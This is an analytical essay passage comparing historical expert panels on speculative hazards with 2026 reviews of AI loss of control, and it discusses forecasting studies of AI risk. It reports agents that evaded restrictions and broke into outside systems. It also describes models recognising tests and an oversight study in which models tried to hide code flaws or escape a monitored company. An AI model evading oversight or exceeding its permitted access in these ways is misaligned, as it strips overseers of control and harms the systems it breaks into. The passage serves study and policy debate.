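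Bengio's comment on the UN brief used almost the same three conditions as the 2026 safety report. In the press release of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, he said that all three had been met that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". This is true of the break-in, but the safety report set a stricter condition, requiring capabilities sufficient to undermine human control in a way that people could not easily reverse. The agents did not have such capabilities.

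*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause began the day before the UN panel released its brief. OpenAI now trains its leading models without a live internet connection, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This episode also does not meet the safety report's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop the work. However, it was the second failure of containment within months, which supports the UN panel's warning that stopping one incident does not guarantee control later.

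Another difficulty is that the safety report's definition requires loss of control to be irreversible or nearly so, which excludes any incident from which people recover. The statement that loss of control has never happened would then remain true until it was too late for a warning to be useful. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which found no common and usable definition in the literature, proposes a scale based on an event's severity and duration. The incidents of 2026 would rank near the bottom of such a scale, but a panel could use it to report whether later ones ranked higher.

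### Too alarmed or too cautious

Critics disagree about whether the reviews exaggerate the danger. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls talk of AI agents going "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides important issues. This criticism applies to much of the news coverage but less to the safety report, which defines capabilities such as deception in terms of a system's outputs and their effects. Under that definition, a model can deceive people without having experience or intention in the human sense.

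Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the UN panel treated the OpenAI incident mainly as a fault in the models, when it was mainly a company's failure of oversight. On this view, the remedy is ordinary corporate liability, and searching for technical fixes distracts from it. They also questioned the panel's choice of this case for its first brief and criticised the panel's lack of transparency.

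In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) had made a related complaint about the preliminary report in July. Salvaggio argued that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. Salvaggio found one of the panel's remarks sensible, that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm, but thought the rest of the report undermined it.

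The panel's announcement of the brief partly answers these critics. The immediate lesson it gives is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", and Qinghua Lu, a panel member, called for safeguards that cover both the AI and the system around it. Misalignment and negligence are also compatible explanations. OpenAI chose the training methods, the tests and the restrictions, so it can be responsible for the incident even if misalignment is the right technical description of what the agents did. But Tucker and colleagues are right that emphasis matters, because a minister may fund research after hearing about misalignment but write a liability law after hearing about negligence.

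*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that most discussions focus on whether people can constrain an AI system, when what matters is whether they keep control of things they care about, such as a reliable food supply. People could lose that control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gained it. The 2026 safety report is open to this criticism because it sets passive loss of control aside. One possible defense is that a narrower definition makes the subject easier to study, and that some effects of relying on AI are covered elsewhere.

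Neither review recommends a policy, and the UN brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, so a reader could also find the reviews too cautious. They make no recommendations because of their mandates, and governments might not have supported the projects if they had. Leaving out a probability is also defensible, but it leaves governments to choose among opinions that range from calling such a loss implausible to calling it likely. Researchers have tried to estimate the probability through forecasting studies, with mixed success.

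The UN panel's dependence on companies is a more practical weakness. Its account of the incident drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and wider research. The panel had no power to demand records, so if Lovely is right that OpenAI left the servers unexplained, the panel could not explain them either. The servers may be the part of the incident most relevant to control.

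### The same people on both reviews

Bengio is one of several links between the two reviews. Amandeep Gill was the UN's nominee on the safety report's advisory panel in 2024 and now coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, helps run the safety report's secretariat, and several of its members contributed to the UN panel's report. Russell and Vincent Conitzer, who wrote the safety chapter of AAAI's 2025 report, were senior advisers to the safety report in 2026.

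Bengio also has a professional interest in one possible solution. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is trying to develop AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The 2026 edition describes this approach as one of several potentially promising ways to address misalignment. The list of contributors discloses Bengio's affiliation with LawZero, but it would have been better to repeat it beside that passage.

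Some overlap is to be expected, because few people understand the subject well and many of them will turn up on any panel. Bengio is only one of the UN panel's 40 members, and he shares the chair with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The secretariat that Gill coordinates does not direct the scientific work. Despite the overlap, the UN brief defined loss of control more broadly than the safety report had seven months earlier.

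The UN panel and the safety report both conclude that reliable control is lacking, but a government should not count this as two independent findings, because they draw on much of the same research and share some of their leadership. The UN panel could add more by having members who took no part in the safety report examine the question. Its wider membership may also help it politically. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The United States voted against the panel, which shows that the panel has not yet secured that legitimacy everywhere.

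## What the panels had in common and how panels err

The table sets the eight cases side by side. Where a case includes several reviews, the row picks out the main differences between them.

| Case | Who commissioned it | Charge | Who sat on it | What it left out | Form of answer | How later readers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | US National Academy of Sciences | Consider the hazard and recommend action | Mostly molecular biologists who used the technique | Deliberate misuse, wider ethics | Levels of containment matched to experiments | Routine cloning proved safe; people still dispute the motives |
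| Nuclear winter, 1985 and 2025 | Department of Defense, then Congress | Effects on the atmosphere; from 2025 also on society | In 1985, scientists (three had helped create the hypothesis) and two retired admirals | Fallout; in 1985 also harm to living things | Range of modelled outcomes | The possibility has held up; the amount of soot is still in dispute |
| Atmospheric ignition and colliders, 1946–2008 | The project or laboratory under review | Whether a bomb or collider could destroy the Earth | Physicists, many from the same project | How much risk the public should accept | Physical arguments, some with upper bounds | Measurements support the conclusions; Kent found errors in the bounds |
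| Grey goo, 2004 | British government | Benefits and risks of all nanotechnology | Scientists, engineers, a philosopher, a consumer advocate and others | What replicators would do; engineered organisms | Feasibility judgement | Nobody has built a replicator |
| Molecular manufacturing, 2006 | US Congress | Feasibility of molecular self-assembly | Researchers, industry, an economist, a lawyer | Runaway replication | Performance not predictable | Still largely true |
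| Mirror bacteria, 2024–26 | The first authors themselves; later a fund, agencies and others | Risks of making one, and how to respond | Biologists from many fields, some of whom had hoped to make one | Any probability | Disaster not ruled out, so nobody should build one | Ecologists dispute it; no direct test is safe |
| AI researchers' panels, 2008–25 | AAAI and AI100 | Long-term AI, including loss of control; in 2016, city life in 2030 | Almost all AI researchers | In 2009, the reasons for its scepticism; in 2016, military uses | Scepticism, later an argument and a survey | Right in the short term, too slow about progress |
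| International AI reviews, 2024–26 | Governments, then the UN General Assembly | Summarise the evidence without advising on policy | More than 100 contributors; 40 UN panel members | Passive loss of control (2026 report); military uses (UN) | Existing systems fall short; experts disagree about later ones | The verdict held, but its evidence was soon out of date |

### Patterns in the table

What a report omits depends mostly on its statement of task. The 1985 nuclear winter committee could not consider agriculture, so readers had to look elsewhere for an assessment of the famine risk. But panels also change the scope themselves. The biologists of 1974 left out deliberate misuse even though they had almost complete freedom, and the molecular manufacturing committee went beyond what Congress had asked.

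Five of the cases concern something that nobody had built. In four of them (grey goo, molecular manufacturing and the two AI cases), the panels mostly considered whether it was possible or close, and wrote much less about what would follow. The mirror bacteria panel spent most of its effort on the consequences. If a panel stops at feasibility and its forecast turns out wrong, governments have no analysis of the consequences to use.

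Few panels described evidence that would change their conclusions. The LHC physicists did, by naming the early collisions that would test their furnace model, and the Asilomar scheme let researchers relax containment once they had shown that a piece of DNA was harmless. The 2006 committee named quantities to measure, but no result that should reopen the question. Adamala and colleagues would accept "compelling evidence" that mirror bacteria are safe, but did not say what that evidence might be.

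Panel members usually came from the field under review, though the two nanotechnology panels were more mixed. Knowing that a panel is made up of insiders doesn't help predict which way it will err. Insiders raised the alarm about recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria, but they also gave the reassurances about colliders and, in 2009, about AI.

Researchers who study expert panels have looked at other examples, mostly in nutrition and environmental science.

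### A single voice in public

Stephen Hilgartner of Cornell University analysed expert advice as a form of theatre in his book *Science on Stage*, which compares three National Academy of Sciences reports on diet and health. One was very influential, critics largely discredited another, and the academy cancelled the third before publication. *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts* (Hilgartner, 2000) explains that the academy's credibility depended partly on controlling what the public could see. Committees argued in private, then published a single account of what they agreed on. The academy also publicly described its private procedures as impersonal and free of vested interests. Critics attacked the reports by pointing to uncertainty, finding experts who disagreed and alleging bias, sometimes using leaks from insiders.

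The report of the 2009 AI panel, which was not an academy committee, also sounded more confident than several of the panel's members were.

Opening every meeting might not solve this, because Hilgartner warns that observers may just drive sensitive conversations somewhere more private. In his view, institutions will always control some information, and the useful question is who controls which parts of it. His three cases show how an academy builds and loses authority, but they do not show whether closed deliberation makes its conclusions less accurate.

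### Where science ends and policy begins

In their 2019 book *Discerning Experts*, Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and five colleagues studied much larger projects: the American acid rain programme of the 1980s, the international assessments of ozone depletion, and efforts to predict how melting Antarctic ice would raise the sea. Each involved hundreds of scientists and tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The researchers used archives and 47 interviews with 42 of the scientists. According to Stewart's (2021) review of the same name, they found no consistent line between the technical and the political. How fast an ice sheet is melting is a factual question, but whether the result is "dangerous" also depends on what people value and how well they can adapt.

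The scientists knew this was awkward. Many came to believe that an international assessment would seem more objective than a national one, and they became even more careful to avoid recommending policies. Oppenheimer and colleagues think this caution can go too far, because the public sometimes depends on scientists to notice a threat and say what to do about it. They would replace the strict boundary between science and policy with a continuum. Stewart objects that they generalise broadly from three cases, with a focus on the United States, and that their lessons are not entirely new.

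The RHIC panel also made a judgement about acceptable risk in the middle of a calculation when it called one of its bounds "comfortable". Even after the panel removed the word, somebody still had to decide whether the bound was low enough.

### Do scientists prefer the less dramatic answer?

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes, Oppenheimer and one other researcher propose that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". All four also worked on the book about assessments. They argue that scientists value restraint and therefore demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Scientists also fear being accused of crying wolf more than being accused of warning too late.

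In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank much faster than climate models had predicted. But the IPCC's first report projected more warming than occurred, and its later temperature projections were about right.

In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unexpectedly warm, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused NASA of causing panic. A NASA spokesman said that the agency would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". When Brysse and colleagues interviewed ozone and ice-sheet scientists between 2008 and 2011, Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best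 guesses about climate change were often more dire than the estimates they published.

Their other example was the IPCC's 2007 report, which projected that sea level would rise 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The panel could calculate how much warming oceans, melting mountain glaciers and surface melting of the ice sheets would raise sea level. It could not reliably calculate how much the flow of ice into the sea might speed up, so it assumed the flow would stay roughly constant. Some scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres.

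This example may have a simpler explanation than a dislike of drama. If a panel adds up four parts but leaves out possible growth in one of them because nobody can model it, the total will tend to be too low, even if the panel's members are willing to alarm people. The difference matters because a panel can correct an omission by giving a rough range for that growth, while a culture of restraint is much harder to change.

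The thesis has other weaknesses. Several of the comparisons Brysse and colleagues used are not independent, because they relied on the same observations, especially of sea level. Other climate scientists reject the general claim that their field underestimated the problem. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg of Harvard said that projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. Berg was criticising the op-ed, not the Brysse paper, but the objection applies to any version of the thesis that goes beyond particular effects such as sea level.

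The eight cases give the thesis mixed support. The AI researchers of 2009 underestimated the pace of their field, and the 2026 safety report's description of laboratory evidence soon looked too mild. But participants at Asilomar treated routine cloning as more dangerous than it proved to be, and the first nuclear winter models overstated how much continents would cool. A panel that has to approve an experiment probably feels different pressures from a group that wants to warn about one. Most speculative hazards also have no outcome against which to measure the error.

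### Who should judge

Richard Posner, an American federal judge, thought scientists should not make the final decision on experiments in their own field. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, he proposed that Congress consider creating a federal catastrophic-risks assessment board. The board would review all research projects in certain areas, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics, and forbid any that created "an undue risk to human survival". He also wanted lawyers with scientific training to take part in these decisions because he expected them to be more impartial.

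In the talk *Black Holes at the LHC*, Mangano, one of the physicists who had reviewed the collider's safety, quoted the proposal and a related complaint that Brookhaven's director had appointed only physicists with a professional interest in seeing the RHIC experiments go ahead. Mangano dismissed the proposals for reducing such risks as "if not just useless, irresponsible", and asked how a judge would decide who counted as an expert. That is a good question, but it doesn't answer the complaint about professional interests.

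One step in Mangano's own work shows what a board of outsiders could miss. The safety argument relied on old white dwarfs, which dangerous black holes should have consumed long ago. But matter falling into a black hole gives off radiation, which pushes back on the matter behind it and can slow the black hole's growth. If most of the absorbed mass escaped as radiation, the black hole would need roughly 230 million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). Growing from one kilogram to the mass of the Sun takes about 70 such steps:

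70 × 230 million years ≈ 16 billion years

If escaping radiation slowed a black hole's growth, the black hole would take longer than the age of the universe to consume a white dwarf, and the survival of white dwarfs would not be evidence of safety. A lawyer would have been unlikely to raise this problem. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano resolved it by calculating that a white dwarf is too opaque for the radiation to escape and slow the growth.

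Insiders can miss things too. Kent, a physicist who had not worked on the RHIC review, noticed that the panel had misjudged its own bounds. Critics like Kent, who know the subject but have no stake in the project, seem the most useful, though they can be hard to find in a small field. Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Scientific Advice to Government* cautions that reforms meant to reduce bias and increase openness may be weakening expert panels. Excluding everyone with an interest in the project could protect a panel from accusations of bias but leave it without anyone who understands the machine.

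Posner's board would also have to say how much risk is "undue", the question that divided Kent from the physicists. Its members would be blamed for a disaster but not for a missed discovery, so they might reject too many experiments. A national board also could not have stopped the LHC, which is in Europe. The closest precedent is probably the NIH committee on recombinant DNA, whose rules bound only the laboratories that NIH ran or funded. Still, laboratories tend to both calculate the risk and decide whether to accept it, and Posner's proposal would leave the calculation to physicists and give the decision to a body with no stake in the machine.

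### The tournament of 2022

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers ask many people for probabilities and score the answers once the outcomes are known, rather than asking a panel to agree on a text. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurately predicting events up to about two years away. Participants made forecasts and argued over them in several stages, and were paid for accuracy and for persuading others.

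The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much during four months of discussion. Some participants blamed the format, in which people often waited days for a reply to a written comment.

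The numbers also warrant some caution. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. The effect is probably much smaller among people used to working with probabilities, but the organisers had not tested that.

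The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The groups were much closer on the probability of a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

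This study asked participants what evidence would change their minds, which few of the panels had done. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues later interviewed 24 people for *Conditional Trees* and produced 75 more questions of this kind.

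### How the forecasts have scored

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that the participants had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
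| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology. Individual participants in both groups were no more accurate than simple forecasts that assumed no change or extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to collect separate estimates before a panel starts negotiating its text.

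People who did well on the short-term questions did not have consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, so the scores cannot show whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is the better estimate for extinction from AI. Waiting a few years will not help much either, because both estimates make survival over that period very likely. If each group's risk were spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the chance of reaching 2030 without extinction from AI would be about 99.7% on the experts' estimate and 99.96% on the superforecasters'. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on such forecasts comes too slowly.

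In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its forecasts have also tended to be too low. In April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that before the survey closed, a model had already passed three hours. On how much AI will change society by 2040, superforecasters had raised their estimates about twice as much as experts over nine months, and the two groups now nearly agreed. Events apparently changed their estimates where argument had not, though this question was not about extinction.

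Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers gave about 2054 as the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on four of five tests and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, which measured skill at cyberattacks.

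Conditional forecasts may be more useful to governments than a single probability, because governments can watch which condition is being met. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The 2025 safety report drew the same distinction without giving comparable numbers.

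Writing a survey's questions gives someone much the same influence as writing a panel's statement of task. One LEAP question asked people to predict what the panel itself would later conclude about AI progress, but the institute first presented the answers as direct estimates of progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out the difference and argued that many respondents had probably misread the question. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

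Panels could also soon get hundreds of competent AI forecasts for very little money. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to be statistically significant. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to less ordinary questions, including conditional ones. Nobody can check the accuracy of either human or AI forecasters on a catastrophe that has never happened.

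## Whether the historical cases bear on present arguments about AI

Forecasts cannot settle the question, so people who argue about AI often turn to history. Many cite grey goo to suggest that the fear of losing control of AI is mistaken. Others cite the 2009 AI panel, the first atomic test and the biologists' 1974 moratorium to argue for more caution.

A past case is a useful guide to AI only if the two are alike in the ways that affected how the past case turned out. The table compares the past cases with AI on six features that mattered in the earlier reviews.

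| Feature | Assemblers, 2004 | Atomic test and colliders | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers study the dangerous thing? | No, nobody had built one | Not in advance, but they could study the particles and reactions involved | Yes, laboratories had already made altered bacteria | In part: capable agents exist, but none that could escape control for good |
| Is there measurable experimental progress? | None towards a replicator | Yes | Yes, rapid | Yes, rapid |
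| Does nature offer a precedent? | Cells copy themselves, but they are not mechanical | Cosmic rays, for colliders | Some bacteria exchange genes in the wild | None that is close |
| Does a theory give an upper bound? | No, only limits on speed | Yes for colliders; a safety margin for the bomb | No | No |
| How much money and rivalry drive the work? | Little money for the machines themselves | A wartime race for the bomb, public money for colliders | Public grants and some scientific rivalry | Very large investments by competing companies and countries |
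| Can the hazard adapt to its examiners? | No known design could | No | Bacteria evolve, but cannot recognise a test | Yes, some models recognise tests |

### Grey goo was a false alarm

In September 2026 the columnist Marie Boran listed grey goo among the "overblown" panics that greet new technologies. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (Kitson, 2026), she predicts that in 30 years someone will be writing about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s. An Aeon essay, reposted by Globeistan as *Techno-pipe dreams*, makes a briefer comparison, suggesting that grey goo in the late 1990s, like superintelligent AI today, was the creation that might punish human hubris.

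The argument is that intelligent people wrongly believed grey goo could destroy the world, and that the fear of losing control of AI is the same kind of belief and so is probably wrong too.

Most specialists in nanoscale chemistry and physics did not expect grey goo, although intelligent people took it seriously. By contrast, some of the warnings about AI come from the people who build it. Boran concedes this and calls it "genuinely new", but the biologists of 1974 also warned about their own experiments.

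Philip Ball objects to treating AI's builders as authorities on its dangers. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, he discusses Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from, and argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of its own genius. His argument is a good reason to check the claims, but they could be true even if they flatter the people making them.

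The meaning of "false alarm" is also unclear here. Richard Jones, the physicist who criticised Drexler's designs in 2004, writes in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* (Soft Machines) that there has been "close to zero progress" towards them since 2005, though he still avoids calling them impossible. The alarm was false in the sense that nobody built the machine, so nobody learned what it would have done. AI companies, by contrast, keep releasing more capable systems.

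One of Drexler's supporters maintained that a billion dollars a year for a decade would have made Drexler's nanotechnology work. Jones answers that if this were true, someone in Europe or the Far East would have done it. Investors have since put far more than that into AI, and it has produced working systems. This is the largest difference between the two cases, and Jones's argument loses most of its force when applied to AI.

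### What the comparison gets right

The sceptics still have a serious case. Jones recalls a 2005 conference where many participants expected nanotechnology to end disease and old age, and expected intelligent machines to merge with people or surpass them. The same community made both forecasts, and its record on nanotechnology is a reason to discount what it predicted about AI.

The argument for losing control of AI also has many steps. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski begins listing the premises it needs with the plain observation that thinking minds exist. A version for loss of control might require that AI becomes far more capable than people, that some system pursues goals nobody intended, that it evades its safeguards, that it can do harm on a large scale, and that people cannot recover. If each of these five steps has a 70% chance given the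 ones before it, the chance of all five is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

If each of the five steps had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. At 90% per step, it would have about a 59% chance. A long chain is a reason for a lower estimate, but it doesn't make the risk negligible. People could also lose control by a different route, such as gradually handing over decisions. In 2026, AI agents evaded restrictions and broke into outside systems, while nobody has observed anything comparable for grey goo. Parts of the AI chain are therefore less speculative than when Cegłowski spoke.

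Vague terms are another weakness. Jones notes that artificial general intelligence once suggested superintelligence with agency and some kind of consciousness, while a definition now common in Silicon Valley requires only a machine that can do any economically productive activity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Someone who uses these words loosely can never be proved wrong, which makes their forecast less useful but does little to show whether the hazard is real.

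Physical and institutional limits also slow the effects of a technology. Freitas calculated that waste heat would limit how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. AI faces similar limits, since a drug that an AI system designs in an afternoon still needs years of clinical trials.

### Between alarm and dismissal

The drug example comes from *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a new research organisation. The paper charts views about AI by whether a person takes seriously AI's potential to transform society and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects.

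People who answer yes only to the first question expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI company leaders in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who think the main way to keep society safe is to slow AI down. People who answer yes only to the second question treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to protect them from disruption. Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of the effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change.

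This position is more moderate than the grey goo argument because it does not depend on AI falling short of expectations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor classed electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word allows for very large changes. They rejected treating AI as something like a separate species.

Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Such results can go out of date within months, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials regularly with better models. Their view is therefore easier to test than the scepticism of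 2009. If agents begin to do good open-ended research, one of the main supports for that view will weaken.

The bottleneck argument offers limited reassurance about control because bottlenecks mostly restrain people who follow the rules. A drug company has to wait for a regulator, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without permission. Kapoor and colleagues also want a range of other defences, including making AI systems share human aims, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected.

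### The experts were calm in 2009

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers reported overall scepticism about a large-scale loss of control, and AI then advanced much faster than they had expected. Yampolskiy and other critics have cited the panel as an example of misplaced scepticism. One could easily conclude from this that experts' lack of alarm is weak evidence of safety.

But the panel doubted that there would be a loss of control, and none has happened on a large scale. Faster progress is a separate matter, so the argument needs a further premise, that the experts were calm mainly because progress was slow. Selman's later account supports this premise. Horvitz and Selman had also noticed some signs of faster change at the time. Their interim report mentions "an acceleration in the fielding of real-world applications" and toolkits that were bringing sophisticated methods to developers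 outside the research community. They did not connect either development with control.

This argument compares AI in 2009 with AI now, and four of the six features have changed. In 2009 there was no highly capable general system to study, progress seemed disappointing, investment was much smaller, and no program could detect that it was being evaluated. AI still lacks the two things that made the collider physicists' confidence reasonable, a close natural precedent and a theory that gives an upper bound.

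A sceptic can reply that experts who misjudge the pace of their field can err in either direction, and that AI researchers of earlier decades promised too much. If so, expert alarm is weak evidence as well. How much weight an expert opinion deserves depends on the reasons behind it. Experts' calm is evidence of safety only to the extent that they would be less calm if there were a danger. Suppose the chance of a real danger is 10%, and experts would be calm 90% of the time if there were none and 80% of the time if there were one, because it would still seem distant. Their calm then lowers the chance only to about 9%. If they had a calculation that would expose a real danger 99% of the time, their calm would lower the chance to about 0.1%. The 2009 report contains no such calculation.

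The argument also applies to fewer experts than it once did, because many are no longer calm. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, said on British television that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable".

### The Compton constant

According to a popular story, physicists calculated the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead because it was low enough. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating a comparable figure for AI, the probability that powerful AI will escape human control, and calls it the Compton constant after Arthur Compton. Max Tegmark, one of the paper's four authors, also wants the law to make AI companies show independent experts, with numbers, that their systems are safe enough. The reasoning is that AI companies are taking the same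 kind of risk as the physicists did, so they should also work out the odds before they act.

The history is wrong, because no known calculation produced the figure that Compton supposedly gave. Engels and colleagues call the story "apocryphal", but in the next sentence they credit the estimate with persuading Compton to support the test. They also give the estimate as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in the 1959 interview. These mistakes do little to weaken the proposal, because working out the risk first would be sensible even if nobody had done it in 1945.

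It is harder to say how anyone would calculate the number. Engels and colleagues studied a plan in which a trusted AI model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and three steps at 80% each would succeed only about half the time. To measure single steps, they had language models play games in which one side tried to defeat oversight. In one game a model hid a flaw in a computer program and another looked for it. In another, a model played an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, a second played its monitor, and a third decided what happened. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess:

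chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. The team then estimated how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability, and calculated the best number of steps for overseeing a model whose general ability is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

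| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Escape from a fictional company | 9.4% |
| Hidden flaws in computer code | 10.0% |
| Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate, in which a judge decides which side is right | 51.7% |

The debate result is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who chose at random would be right half the time.

None of these figures is an estimate of the Compton constant. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified and they had to instruct the models to deceive. Even a realistic version would give only the chance that oversight fails if a system tries to escape. Estimating the Compton constant would also require knowing the chance that a system tries to escape and the chance that people could not regain control afterwards, and nobody knows how to measure either.

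Tegmark defended the wider idea in late 2025 in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan. Tegmark compared AI with medicines, whose makers must measure side effects in trials and submit the results to experts with no financial stake. He cited thalidomide, which he said had harmed over 100,000 American babies. The drug injured roughly 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, where the regulator had not approved it, so the true history supports his point better than his version does.

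Dean Ball answered that nobody can prove a negative. He said that aviation regulators set standards for a plane's parts, such as the alloy in a turbine blade, without asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. He also said that researchers cannot find out whether a superintelligent system is safe without building at least large parts of it. Tegmark agreed with the description of aviation, but said that regulators also care about the overall result, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure. That average comes from experience with many flights and many failures, but the risk of an irreversible loss of control could not be measured this way, because there would be no recovery from the first failure.

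A theory can sometimes replace experience, as it did for the atomic test. Cegłowski thinks the Los Alamos physicists could trust their predictions because the laws of nuclear reactions were "straightforward and fairly well understood". No comparable theory predicts what a more capable AI system will do, so people guess. Axios reports that Yampolskiy has put the probability of doom at 99% or more, while Dean Ball gave 0.01% in the debate and later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot.

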